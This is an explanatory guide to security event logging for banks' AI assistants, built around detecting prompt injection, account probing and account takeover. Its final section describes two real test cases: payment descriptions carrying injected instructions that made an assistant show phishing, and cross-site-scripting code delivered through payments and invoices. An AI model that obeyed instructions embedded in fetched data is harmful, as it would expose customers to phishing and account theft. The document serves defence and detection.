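# Security event logging for AI assistants in banking: what to record and how to detect injection, account probing and misuse

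## How a bank's AI assistant works and what a security log is for

A bank's AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to answer customers in ordinary language. A language model is software that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The assistant can fetch a customer's own data, and at some banks it can also act on the account, for instance by setting up a transfer or freezing a card. A security log is a record that lets bank staff notice an attack on the assistant while it is happening, or work out afterwards what happened.

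Banks' AI assistants vary widely in what they can do in 2026. Trust Bank, a digital lender in Singapore, launched a chatbot in September that answers questions about card spending by merchant or category. *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* (Chee, 2026) reports the launch and says that DBS, another Singapore bank, plans to let retail customers block or replace a card by chat from as early as November. In Britain, Revolut (2026) announced an assistant that breaks down last month's coffee spending and freezes lost cards. Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) describes one that sets up savings pots and automatic transfers on request. Starling announced a version for business customers in August (*Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business*, 2026).

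Ryt Bank in Malaysia has gone further by making an assistant its main interface. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the assistant carries out payments that customers request in a sentence or with a photographed bill. These assistants all belong to the banks that run them, but some customers also use agents from outside the bank. Big US banks let those agents see accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

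### One question, from login to answer

A customer opens her banking app in early December and types, "What did I spend on groceries last month?" Banks build their assistants differently, but *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a typed message to a delivered answer into eight stages, though a given system may skip or repeat some. Ryt Bank's design shows where filters can be placed.

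The customer first logs in through the bank's login system, without involving the model. The system checks a password, a fingerprint or a face and opens a session, a period when the bank treats requests from that phone as hers. After login, the bank doesn't check again who is typing unless it adds a step for it.

Her message then reaches the control program, the ordinary software that passes text between the app, the model and the bank's other systems. The program may first run the message through an input filter. Ryt Bank's filter is itself a language model. For each message, it outputs a small structured result that contains much of what a log needs: safe or unsafe, the rule that the message broke, and a text for the customer. But the labels need checking. In one example from Chua and colleagues, a request to see the assistant's instructions is labelled "Code Interpreter Abuse", so an analyst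 who searched the log for prompt injection would miss it.

Next the control program assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The context starts with the bank's instructions, followed by a list of the available tools, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the customer's message. The model doesn't have the customer's transactions yet, so it first outputs a tool call, which is a request to another system. Here the request is to read the account's card payments in the groceries category from 1 to 30 November. The model cannot access the database directly, so the control program either carries out the call or refuses it. At this point, a few lines of ordinary code can check that the account in the call belongs to the customer in the session.

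The transaction service returns, say, 23 payments with dates, amounts and merchant names, and the control program adds them to the context. Until then, all the text in the context came from the bank, the customer or the model. But merchants chose their own names on statements, and if the tool returns transfers as well as card payments, strangers may have written the payment descriptions.

How much data the tool returns matters too. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, tested AI voice agents in simulated workplaces, including a bank call center. The agents could either read raw customer records or only query an intermediate layer and use the results. A language model acting as the attacker tried to get past the identity check or extract private data. The intermediate layer prevented both, but the attacker could still persuade agents to exceed their authority, plant false instructions and tie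 up their capacity.

With the transactions in its context, the model runs a second time and produces the answer, "You spent £312.40 on groceries in November." An output filter may check the text, for example for card numbers, before the app shows it. A payment would need another step. Ryt Bank, for example, shows the customer a summary to approve, decline or edit, and Malaysian rules require two-factor authentication once a transfer to another person, or the day's total of such transfers, exceeds 250 ringgit. A question about groceries triggers no such check, so the bank has released a month of her purchases based only on her login.

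By the end, text from several authors sits in one context, and no single system has handled every step.

| Step | Who wrote the text that enters the context | System that can record the event |
|---|---|---|
| Login | No text enters | Login system |
| Customer's message | The customer, or whoever holds her phone | App server, control program |
| Input filter | Usually no text enters | Filter |
| Bank's instructions and tool list | Bank staff and their suppliers | Control program |
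| Tool call | The model | Control program, transaction service |
| Fetched transactions | The bank, merchants, people who sent payments | Transaction service, control program |
| Answer | The model | Control program |
| Output filter | Usually no text enters | Filter |
| Reply on screen | The model, or the bank if a standard refusal replaces the answer | App server |

### Security events and event records

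*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as an observable occurrence in a computing asset, and a log as a set of entries, each about one event. The guide is still a draft, according to NIST's *Log Management* page, and in it NIST asked reviewers whether it should cover new technologies such as generative AI.

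By that definition, every step in the table is an event. A security event is one that may help to detect or investigate an attack. NIST's glossary gives an older and a newer definition of *security-relevant event*. The older one, from a US Defense Department standard, covers attempts to change a system's security state, such as changing a password, and attempts to break its rules, such as too many logins. The newer one covers any occurrence with potential security implications that may require follow-up, even if that only means noting it.

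The grocery question is a reason to use the broader definition for an assistant. It changes no setting and breaks no rule, so the older definition excludes it. But if the bank learns a week later that someone else was holding the phone, the record of the assistant fetching the customer's transactions shows what the intruder learned. The bank has to record that fetch before anyone can know whether it matters.

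An event record is the log's structured entry for one such event. CSF Tools' *Audit Record Content* reproduces a NIST requirement that audit records include the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome and the identity of those involved. For the grocery question's tool call, the record might show that the assistant's control program read card transactions in the transaction service at 14:02:11, for this customer in this session, and that the read succeeded and returned 23 rows. Identity is harder to record than the other items because the customer asked the question, the model selected the tool, and the control program made the call. If the record names only the control program, the identity will be the same for every customer.

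Banks keep other records of the same conversation, but these are not a substitute for the security log. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, distinguishes security logs from logs used for debugging and logs used for business purposes such as billing. For an assistant, the debugging log is a trace that records the assembled context, the model version and how long each step took. Engineers may keep traces only briefly and for only a sample of requests. That is enough for debugging, but an investigator who needs a particular session from months earlier may find no trace of it.

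A customer service transcript records what the customer and the assistant wrote, for staff who handle complaints. If it omits the tool calls and fetched data, it will not show an instruction that arrived in a payment description, and the complaint handler will see only an odd reply to a normal question. The transaction ledger records money that moved, for accountants, auditors and the customer. The grocery question moves no money, so it does not appear in the ledger.

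### Three threats

Prompt injection works because instructions and data share one context. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model does not inherently distinguish between the two. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

In direct prompt injection, the person typing tries to make the model ignore the bank's instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user tells a financial assistant to drop its safety rules and list the card numbers that the system processed last. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in data that the assistant reads later, so the attacker needs no access to the assistant. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a command in a CV that recruiting software will process. In banking,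 a stranger could send a customer a tiny payment with a command in its description. When she asks about her spending days later, the tool fetches the description and the command enters the context of her own session, even though she typed nothing wrong.

Account probing means repeated queries to learn which accounts, cards or personal details are valid. For example, someone gives an assistant a birth date, learns that it does not match, and tries another. Li and colleagues list guessing birth dates and Social Security digits among the ways to impersonate a bank's customer. A single wrong answer is unremarkable because customers often mistype their own details.

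Account takeover means gaining control of another person's account. It may start with a detail confirmed by probing, or with a stolen phone or password. The intruder might then ask for a change of address and, the next day, a replacement card. A bank may well want its assistant to provide both services. Starling Bank lists "what is my PIN?" among the questions customers can ask its assistant, which responds with guidance, but a thief would type that question in the same words as a customer who had forgotten the PIN.

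### What a web log leaves out

A web server typically writes one line for each request: the time, the sender's network address, the page requested, a status code and the size of the reply. On a conventional banking site, that line reveals a fair amount about what the user is doing. The form for changing an address has its own web address, and a run of failed logins can show up as a run of error codes. With a chat assistant, the log can lose most of this information. Every message may go to the same web address, and the reply comes back with the code for success even when its text is a refusal. Three lines from 14:02 could record the grocery question, an attempt at direct injection and somebody's seventeenth guess at a birth date, and look alike except for the sender and the size.

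According to OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet*, the general reason to log inside the application is that it has the most information about who the user is and what a request did, which the equipment around it often can't access. An AI assistant needs more monitoring than an ordinary application. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends monitoring the model's behavior and the meaning of its inputs and outputs, and correlating signals over time.

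An injection attack is in the text itself, while probing and takeover show mostly in the sequence of events, so a detector (a rule or model that marks suspicious events) has to join events by customer, device or session to find them. The sequence can also expose injection. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and points out that failed tool calls could reveal it early.

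### Metadata and the customer's words

Metadata are the facts about an exchange other than its words, such as the time, the user, the tool and the filter result. Conversation content is what the customer and the assistant wrote. The fetched transactions are strictly neither, so a bank that stores every message and reply but nothing else has no copy of a command that came in with a payment.

A tool call can contain both metadata and content. The tool's name is metadata, but its parameters can repeat what the customer typed. A search for payments to a named clinic reveals much more about a customer than "Groceries, November" does. OWASP therefore allows for a summary of the parameters, or a hash (a fixed-length code computed from them), in place of the full text.

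Metadata are very useful for detecting account probing, because a bank can count failed identity checks without recording the conversation. They are less useful for detecting injection, because an attack that the filter missed looks like any other message in the metadata. That is a good reason to take seriously David C's advice to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Ryt Bank's assistant does nearly the opposite. It discards the prompts, the model's inferences, the extracted payment fields and the decisions when a session ends. Chua and colleagues present this as a way to limit the damage from a breach, but they also describe a verifiable audit trail. It is hard to see how that trail could explain a disputed payment weeks later without the prompts and decisions.

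A bank cannot keep everything in its assistant's logs. Privacy law limits how long it may hold what customers typed, though other rules require it to keep certain records. Customers also type things the bank never asked for, such as the illness behind a missed payment or a full card number with its PIN. A log of complete contexts would copy all this, along with months of transactions, into a second store with its own set of readers. A thief who reached that store could take the data without attacking the assistant. OWASP raises the same concern about documents that an assistant retrieves, and recommends logging identifiers and hashes instead of the text. A bank can do the same with transactions because the ledger still holds the originals.

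A bank's promises to customers also affect this choice. Revolut promises that its outside AI partners never store personal information, and Starling Bank promises that all data remain within its own Google Cloud environment. Both promises allow the bank to keep its own log. Revolut's promise makes that log more necessary, because a supplier that stores no personal information cannot help the bank reconstruct a conversation afterwards, and anything the bank did not record is lost.

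## Which events to log: OWASP's standard and Microsoft's audit record

A bank can start its list of events from two published sources. OWASP's security standard for AI systems, released as version 1.0 in 2026, has a chapter on logging that lists what a system should log but leaves the format open. Microsoft publishes the format of the audit records it keeps for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office programs. This format is in daily use, but it suits employees who ask about documents, so a bank would have to add to it.

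### OWASP's requirements and their levels

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, each meant to be testable by an assessor. Chapter 12 covers monitoring, logging and anomaly detection. Every requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI systems, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 adds controls for systems that serve customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 is for systems that must withstand sophisticated attacks, such as high-value targets and systems in regulated industries.

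A bank's assistant fits the descriptions of both Level 2 and Level 3. OWASP advises most production systems to reach at least Level 2. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's article for the assurance company LRQA, recommends Level 3 where business impact, regulation or pressure from attackers justifies it. By that test, an assistant that only explains fees could stay at Level 2, while one that changes addresses or moves money belongs at Level 3.

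The chapter changed a great deal before version 1.0, and old drafts are still online. On 19 June 2026 Rico Komenda, one of the project's leaders, moved twelve logging requirements into it from six other chapters so that developers could find them in one place. Komenda's summary of the change, *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12*, gives a fair idea of what OWASP wants logged. The log should include the filter's result and confidence score, the supplier's exact model identifier, and each retrieval of outside documents. For an agent's actions, it should include identity, scope, authorization decisions, parameters and outcomes. Operators should also log every use of an emergency stop and keep unalterable records of changes to the model.

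A notice from OWASP (2026) for a talk on 25 June still listed more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, over twice the number in version 1.0. In October, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quoted two requirements from the logging chapter. Under requirement 12.1.1, logs of AI interactions must include session context and "AI-specific telemetry", meaning measurements that an ordinary application would not produce. Under requirement 12.4.2, when a system takes a security-critical action on its own initiative, the log must record who approved the action, when, with which parameters and with what result. This rule would apply to an assistant that noticed an upcoming bill and moved money to cover it, but not to the grocery question, since the customer asked it.

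Requirement 12.1.1 is so brief that a developer could satisfy it with very little. An earlier draft is more useful as a checklist. *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, a partial Japanese translation from the time when the chapter was number 13, has a Level 1 requirement that names the items:

- time, user and session
- model version and version of the operator's instructions
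- number of tokens and a hash of the input
- confidence score and the filter's decisions

The draft requires detection of excessive retries and systematic probing at Level 2. Level 3 adds analysis of whole conversations, to catch attacks in which no single message looks malicious. Both need records that a program can join by session, so a bank that aims for Level 3 has to plan for it when designing the log.

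### Whether the text belongs in the log

The same draft ruled out logging prompts or replies by default. It allowed logging the full text only after a security event, such as a filter alert, or where explicit consent and a documented legal basis required it. The wording of 12.1.1 in *Agentic process evidence* has no such limit. Privacy law still restricts what a bank may log, regardless of what OWASP recommends.

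A bank that followed the draft's rule would keep the text of attacks that its filter recognized and discard the text of those it missed, which are the ones an investigator most needs to read. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security controls, instead requires logs to include the exact input and output, along with the time, the user account, the origin of the request and the model version.

OpenTelemetry is closer to the OWASP draft. It is an open-source project that sets common names for the measurements that programs emit, so that one monitoring tool can read data from many suppliers. Its 2025 conventions for generative AI left out message text unless the operator chose to include it. They also described another option, in which the operator stores the text separately and the log holds only a reference to it. The OWASP draft also required a common format, with at least the model, the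 provider, the type of operation and the token counts. OpenTelemetry has standard names for all four, so a bank that adopts them can meet that requirement with little extra work.

None of these documents is settled. OWASP is already working on version 1.01 and warns that requirement numbers can change, so a bank that cites a requirement in a supplier's contract should include the version, as in v1.0-C12.1.1. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that reached the final-draft stage on 28 August 2026.

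### Microsoft's Copilot record, field by field

Microsoft automatically creates an audit record when someone uses Copilot at an organization with auditing switched on. A record typically covers one user message and Copilot's reply, though it can hold several replies to the same message. It includes the user, the time and the program used, such as Word or Teams.

The *Messages* field lists the messages by identifier and marks which ones the user wrote. Each message can have a true-or-false flag called *JailbreakDetected*. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its rules, so the flag overlaps with what this reference calls direct prompt injection. The field's definition does not include a confidence score or a detection rule, so an analyst cannot rank flagged messages by how suspicious they are. Microsoft also defines a field for message size but does not currently use it.

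*AccessedResources* has an entry for each file, email or other item that Copilot used in response. The entry gives the item's identifier, address, name and type, and any sensitivity label. It also shows what Copilot did with the item, for example whether it read, created or modified it. Three more parts of the entry matter for security:

- *XPIADetected* is true when Microsoft's software has found a "cross prompt injection attack" in the item. This is Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection.
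- *PolicyDetails* names the policy and rules that blocked or restricted Copilot's access.
- *Status* shows whether Copilot's action on the item succeeded or failed.

Attaching the injection flag to the item is good design. The user whose session contains the flag is usually the victim, and a flag on her message would point an analyst toward her. With the flag on the item, the analyst can search for everyone else whose Copilot read it. A bank needs to attach the flag to the payment in the same way, because one sender can put the same instruction in the descriptions of payments to a thousand customers.

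Analysts can learn more by reading these fields together. If Copilot failed to read a file and *PolicyDetails* names a rule, a policy probably stopped it. A failure without policy details may only mean that the file had moved. If the read succeeded and the injection flag is true, Copilot handled a document that contained a suspected attack. The record doesn't show whether the model followed any instruction in it, so the analyst has to look at what Copilot created or modified next.

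Other fields record the name and version of any agent (an assistant set up for a particular task), the plugins in use, and the model's name, version and publisher. An analyst can tell from the plugin field whether an answer drew on a web search. The same log records administrators' actions, such as changing settings or deleting a plugin, so if Copilot begins to behave oddly, the analyst can check whether an administrator recently changed something.

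Microsoft's descriptions of the record differ. The schema (a formal list of fields and their types) in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* has no jailbreak, injection, policy or status fields. One of the overview's sample records, from December 2023, gives the model's name as "DEEP_LEO" but no version, so nobody could use that record to repeat the exchange on the same model. The schema does mark which fields may identify a person, including file names and message identifiers, and a bank could usefully do the same.

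Microsoft also defines the *AgentId* field in two ways. On the main audit page, it is an agent's unique identifier, but in the table that holds these logs in Azure Monitor, Microsoft's log analysis service, it is the agent's version. A detector that counted events by that column could therefore split one agent's activity into several small groups. A security team needs to check real records before relying on a field, especially since a fault once left some of Microsoft's records incomplete.

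### What investigators do with the fields

In June 2026 Microsoft published *See What Happened*, a playbook for investigators. According to the technology news site TechInformed, investigators following it first establish who used the system, when, and through which service. They then look at the resources involved and check whether any alerts fit the wider chain of activity. They use the list of accessed resources to estimate the "blast radius", everything an attacker might have reached through Copilot, and compare unusual access with the organization's data-protection alerts.

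The playbook treats the jailbreak flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. The audit log doesn't contain the full text of prompts or replies, so investigators have to use other Microsoft tools to see what the user wrote. They can use the flag to choose which conversations to open, but if the bank has deleted the text or never kept it, they can't determine whether a flagged conversation was an attack.

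Microsoft also suggests checking any user who generates more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, though heavy use, automated work and testing can all produce that many. That threshold doesn't suit a bank's assistant, because an office worker may use Copilot all day, but few people have 50 questions an hour for their bank. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends first collecting data under normal conditions, then looking for departures from that baseline.

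Another pattern in the playbook transfers better. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, investigators look for an alert that a model's reply exposed login credentials, followed within an hour by someone listing access keys or changing a deployment. Either event alone could be innocent. A bank could similarly search for a change of address followed by a request for a replacement card, but it would need a longer window because the second step might come a day later.

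The playbook also has investigators search for agents that people can use without authenticating, since nobody can reliably trace such an agent's actions to a named person. It depends on several Microsoft security products working together. A bank that builds its own assistant has to connect its login system, control program and transaction service itself.

### Testing both against a map of threats

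Zhang and colleagues offer a way to check these lists for gaps. They divide a request into eight stages, name 14 categories of threat, and match attacks to the traces worth monitoring, which they call artifacts. The categories follow a technical reference on language model applications that is being prepared in Singapore. The mapping comes from a position paper and is an argument about which traces should help, so a bank would still have to measure how well each one works.

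The table compares some of these traces with the OWASP drafts and the Microsoft record.

| Trace to monitor | OWASP's drafts | Microsoft's record |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the user's message | Hash by default, full text after an alert | Jailbreak flag, no text |
| Identity of a fetched item | Retrieval events | Identifier, name and address |
| Hash of the fetched text | Not specified | None |
| Author and age of the fetched text | Tags on documents when someone stores them | None |
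| Unexpected fields or lengths in a tool's output | Alerts when incoming data change format | None |
| Position of fetched text in the context | Not specified | None |
| Invisible characters in a message | Not specified | None |
| Repeated attempts to get past a refusal | Detection of excessive retries | Only by counting jailbreak flags |

A document keeps its identifier when someone edits it, so an investigator who opens a file a week after an attack may find harmless text. A hash of the fetched text, taken when the assistant read it, would at least show that the text had changed. Bank transactions change less often than documents, but an assistant may also read descriptions of products or offers, which merchants can alter.

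The most important gap for a bank is that Microsoft's record omits the author of each item. It includes the item's location and sensitivity label, which may be enough in an office, because an analyst can look up a file's author in the document system. But a list of transactions can contain text from many authors, and if the record contains only "23 transactions", an analyst can't tell from it whether a stranger's words reached the model.

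Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking whether a tool's output has changed from data to instructions. In their example, an email search returns a message disguised as an error report, with an instruction to delete a folder. They reason that services should return structured data, so commands in the output are a strong sign of an attack. That is surely true for a field that should hold a date or an amount. Payment descriptions are harder to check because people often write things like "pay me back next week" or "do not open before Friday", so a detector that flagged every imperative would produce many false alarms.

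Their list includes the position of fetched text because models tend to give more weight to what comes last. In the grocery question, the control program adds the 23 payments after the customer's message, where an injected instruction would have the most effect. But the program, as the bank built it, uses the same order for every such question, so the bank only needs to record the program's version with each exchange and keep a description of how that version assembles the context.

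Counting invisible characters takes little compute and reveals words that an attacker has broken up to get past a filter. The bank has to count them in the original message, because logging only the cleaned text removes the evidence.

This map mostly omits account probing and account takeover, because Zhang and colleagues exclude threats that don't arise from the language model itself. A thief who asks ordinary questions from a stolen phone leaves none of the traces they list for prompt injection. For these threats, the bank has to use older advice, such as OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021), which was written for web applications in general and names logins, failed logins and high-value transactions as events to audit.

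### An event list for a bank

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compares approaches to logging by where a system logs, what it logs and how. A bank logs in several systems at once, so every record needs the time, the customer and the session for an analyst to put events in order. The table gives the rest.

| Event | What to record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Login or identity check | Method, device, network address, result, and which kind of detail failed to match | How the bank identified the person, and whether someone is trying one detail after another |
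| Customer's message | Identifier, length, keyed hash, type of request | Whether the same text is coming from many accounts |
| Fetched data | Source, item identifiers, number of items, hash, author | What the model read and who wrote it |
| Tool call | Tool, parameters, authorization result and rule, customer's confirmation, outcome | What the assistant tried to do and why the bank allowed it |
| Filter decision | Filter version, text it checked, rule, score, action | Whether the filter saw the attack and what it did |
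| Refusal | Which component refused, and a reason code | Whether someone is looking for a way around a rule |
| Reply with a link | Domain, and where the link came from | Whether the assistant sent a customer to an address the bank doesn't control |
| Handover to staff | Reason, staff member, information passed on, changes made | Whether an attacker went on to persuade a person |
| Change to prompts, models or settings | Old and new versions, who made the change, who approved it | Whether behavior changed because the bank changed something |

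When an identity check fails because of a wrong birth date, the log should record that the date was wrong, but not the date itself. An analyst can then count the attempts without the log accumulating nearly correct personal details. A keyed hash, a code the bank computes from a message with a secret key, lets an analyst match identical messages without reading them. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so this only detects messages that were copied exactly.

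The "type of request" is a label, such as *change of address*, that the assistant or a separate program assigns. AWS's *Monitor Connect AI agents by using CloudWatch Logs* describes a comparable event for assistants in customer service centers; the software logs it when it detects a specific intent. These labels let an analyst search millions of sessions for a change of address followed by a card request without opening any session.

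Tool calls need the fullest record because they turn the model's text into actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the request that led to the call, the permissions in force, the inputs with sensitive parts removed, the outputs and the policy decision. It also recommends keeping the chain of delegation at the time of the call. For the grocery question, the record would name the customer and the model as well as the control program.

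The bank should log refused calls as fully as successful ones. If the model requests an account that doesn't belong to the customer and the control program refuses, no data leaves the bank and the customer may see only an apology. The request is still strong evidence of an attack or a fault, and a log of only successful calls would omit it.

When a reply contains a refusal, the record has to show whether it came from a filter or the model. A filter can output a rule and a score, but the model may only write that it can't help. Nothing in the software marks that sentence as a refusal, so the bank needs a program to recognize it, and that program will make mistakes. Similarly, if the model itself decides during a conversation whether an answer to an identity question matches, there may be no failed check to log. A separate service that compares the details would return a result to log every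 time.

Links are on the list because an injected instruction can make the assistant show a customer a link to a false login page. A link's address can also send account data to whoever runs the site. Recording the domain is usually enough to find other affected customers, and the full address may contain the data the bank is trying to protect. An analyst also needs to know where the link came from, because a link on the bank's approved list can be set aside, while one that first appeared in a payment description is urgent.

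*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives a similar list for agents in general and adds updates to memory, the notes an assistant keeps between sessions. If a bank's assistant has memory, each note should count as fetched data when the model reads it back, with the session that produced it recorded as its source. Otherwise an instruction saved in March could take effect in June with no record of where it came from.

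The same paper finds that most agents write to a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends letting only the underlying software write to the log, and using storage that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. For a bank, this means neither the model nor its tools should be able to edit the record of what they did.

### A record for the grocery question

A bank can write one record per event or, like Microsoft, one per exchange. Separate records are safer in a failure because, if the control program logs a tool call before making it, the entry survives even if the program crashes a second later. A second program can then join the entries into one record for the whole exchange, which is easier for analysts to read. The invented record below has this joined form, with shorter identifiers and hashes than a real one would have.

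| Field | Value | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Record | ex-60417, format version 4 | Which fields to expect |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:02:08 to 14:02:14 UTC | When the exchange took place |
| Customer and session | cust-48213, sess-7f19 | Whose data was in reach, and which other events to join |
| Login | Fingerprint, accepted at 13:58:40 | How the bank identified the person |
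| Further identity check | None | Whether the bank checked again after login |
| Device and address | dev-0932, in use since March 2024; 203.0.113.24 | Whether the customer usually connects this way |
| Message | msg-1, 41 characters, keyed hash 9c41e7 | Whether other accounts sent the same text |
| Type of request | Spending by category | What the customer wanted, in general terms |
| Input filter | Version 3.2, passed, score 0.02 | Whether the message looked like an attack |
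| Software | Instructions 118, model of 14 October 2026, control program 5.7 | Which configuration produced the answer |
| Tool call | Read card payments, 14:02:11; chosen by the model in response to msg-1 | What the assistant did and on whose request |
| Parameters | acct-5520, groceries, 1 to 30 November 2026 | Which data the model asked for |
| Authorization | Allowed; account belongs to the customer in the session | Why the bank released the data |
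| Outcome | Success, 23 payments | How much the model received |
| Fetched items | List of 23 payment identifiers, hash 51b0aa | Which payments to look up in the ledger |
| Authors of fetched text | Merchants 23, other senders 0 | Whether strangers' words reached the model |
| Filter on fetched text | Version 3.2, passed, score 0.01 | Whether any payment seemed to contain an instruction |
| Account changes | None | Whether anything needs reversing |
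| Reply | msg-2, 43 characters, keyed hash e20b58 | Whether the reply matches a disputed screenshot |
| Refusal | None | Whether a component blocked the request |
| Links in reply | None | Whether the customer could have followed one |
| Output filter | Version 2.0, passed | Whether the reply contained forbidden data |
| Handover to staff | None | Whether to look for a staff record |
| Text | txt-60417, in a separate store | Where the words are, if the bank has kept them |

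Some fields deliberately contain "None" instead of being left empty. If the field for links were empty, an investigator could not tell whether the reply had no links or the program that looks for them had stopped working.

Suppose the customer reports a week later that her brother had been using her phone. The record shows a familiar device and an accepted fingerprint, so nothing in it would have raised an alarm at the time. It also shows that the model received 23 payments but replied in only 43 characters, so he can't have seen a list of them. The separate store would show that he saw a single total. Microsoft's list of accessed resources likewise covers what Copilot read to answer, not how much of it the user saw.

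Many of these fields have no counterpart in the Microsoft record. *Status* and *PolicyDetails* come closest to the authorization result, but they concern access to files and other office resources. A bank has to know which account a call referred to and whether the person in the session had the right to access it. The Azure Monitor table has columns for the user, network address, agent and model, but none for an account or an authorization result. For a payment, a bank would also need to record the amount, the recipient and what the customer saw before approving it.

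Microsoft's audit record also omits the strength of the login, which matters more to a bank because a user can ask a harmless question about opening hours and request a higher transfer limit in the same session. The record has no fields for refusals, links in replies or handover to staff.

Microsoft's audit record identifies users by an account name or email address and an internal identifier, which suits an employer that knows its staff. But someone probing a bank may have no account there and may never log in. A bank's record must therefore allow "unknown" in the customer field and still include the device, the network address and the account the person asked about, because an analyst has nothing else to connect one failed attempt with the next.

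## Instructions hidden in a payment: two European banks in 2026

In 2026 two security companies tested whether someone could attack a bank's customer through the bank's AI assistant by sending a payment of a cent or two. At bunq, text in a payment description made the assistant show a phishing message (a fake request for login details). At a second European bank, text from outside could run as program code in the customer's banking session. Both banks have since made fixes.

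### A phishing message inside the bunq app

bunq is an online bank in Amsterdam with more than 20 million customers. Its assistant, Finn, works in 38 languages and had answered millions of questions by December 2025, according to bunq (2025). Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe the test that their company, Blue41, carried out. Blue41 sells software that monitors AI assistants, so it has a commercial interest in one of its conclusions, that filters alone are not enough.

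In the test, the attacker sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant for her recent transactions, the description entered the model's context, and the model showed her a phishing message presented as a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message appears in the bank's own app and can mention the customer's real transactions, so it is far more convincing than an email from a stranger.

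Blue41's pages differ on the amount. The April version gives €0.02 throughout, while the later version gives €0.01 in a caption and €0.02 in the text. The later version also refers to bunq only as "a leading European bank". The attack works the same way with either amount, but a detector that looked for payments of exactly one cent would miss a €0.02 payment.

bunq already had filters, and they did not stop the attack. A filter that reads a payment description by itself cannot know what the model will do with it, or what the assistant is able to show or do afterwards. That argument holds whatever Blue41 sells.

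Neither security company describes what the banks logged, but each step would appear in a specific part of a good log. The transaction ledger would show the payment, its sender and its description, and the record of the customer's message would show an ordinary question. The first useful evidence would be in the record of fetched data, which would show that the model read a description written by someone other than the bank, the customer or a familiar merchant. The filter record would show that the text passed and which version of the filter checked it. The record of the reply would show any unfamiliar link. If the customer entered her password on a fake page, the bank would see nothing until the thief logged in, perhaps from a new device.

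In a forum discussion in June, one reader objected that the attack would require the victim to receive a strange payment, ask the assistant about it and then click the link. tvissers (2026), in *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, replied that any question that makes the assistant fetch recent transactions is enough. That seems right, and it makes the attack much more practical because the customer never has to notice the payment, though she still has to believe the assistant's reply.

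Blue41 and the bank discussed passing fewer payment fields to the model, separating data from instructions, restricting links and monitoring replies. Blue41 says it checked the fix together with the bank, but does not say which of these options the bank chose.

### Program code in a reply at a second bank

The second case began when a tester at a security company tried the new assistant at the bank where the company has its business account. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), published on 10 August, does not name the bank. The assistant could read customer data and take actions such as saving a beneficiary (a person or company to pay).

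The flaw is an old one, cross-site scripting (XSS). If a website inserts outside text into a page without precautions, the customer's browser may run code contained in that text. Websites normally encode the text first so that the browser only displays it. This bank's app did not reliably encode the assistant's replies.

One of the tester's attempts was blocked, but within two minutes of first using the chatbot, the tester got code to run in the bank's web application. Such code can send requests to the bank as if the customer had made them. The demonstration only fetched the user's email address and sent it to an outside server. According to Positive Security, the only remaining barrier to emptying the account was multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

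At that point the testers could attack only the company's own session. To show a risk to other people, they tried two ways a stranger could deliver the text, through an invoice that the customer uploads or through the references on two one-cent payments. The invoice test worked when the user asked the assistant to add the beneficiary named in the document. The payment test showed that text from a payment could contribute to the attack, but not that payments alone would have been enough, because the testers repeated some of the instructions in their own message to the assistant. They were wary of sending many such payments through a live banking system.

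| Step | Event record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the assistant to save a beneficiary with a strange name | Tool call | Web page code in the name |
| Filter or other safeguard blocks an attempt | Filter decision | Rule, score and time of the block |
| Later attempt gets through | Filter decision, tool call | A similar request in the same session, now accepted |
| App displays the reply and the code runs | Reply | Web page code in the answer |
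| Code sends requests to the bank | Banking system's own log | Requests in the customer's session that no message or tap explains |
| Data go to an outside server | None at the bank | Nothing, unless the browser reports it |
| Stranger's invoice or payment reaches the assistant | Fetched data | Document or payment identifier, and its author |
| Conversation goes to a member of staff | Handover | Reason, and the messages passed on |

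With a content security policy, the browser could have reported the outside server to the bank. Such a policy is a list, sent with a web page, of the places the page may load code from and send data to. The browser can block anything not on the list and report the attempt. Positive Security found no policy that prevented any step of the attack.

During later tests, the bank's system automatically forwarded one conversation to a human agent. If the agent's screen had also treated the text as part of a web page, the code could have run with the agent's access to customers' accounts. The testers did not try this. A bank that forwards suspicious conversations should therefore display them to staff as plain text and record that it did so.

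Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July and, after getting no response, wrote again at 13:57 on 15 July. The bank acknowledged the report nine minutes later, and at 16:34 it wrote that the issue should be fixed. In a quick retest at 17:15, the app now seemed to encode every reply.

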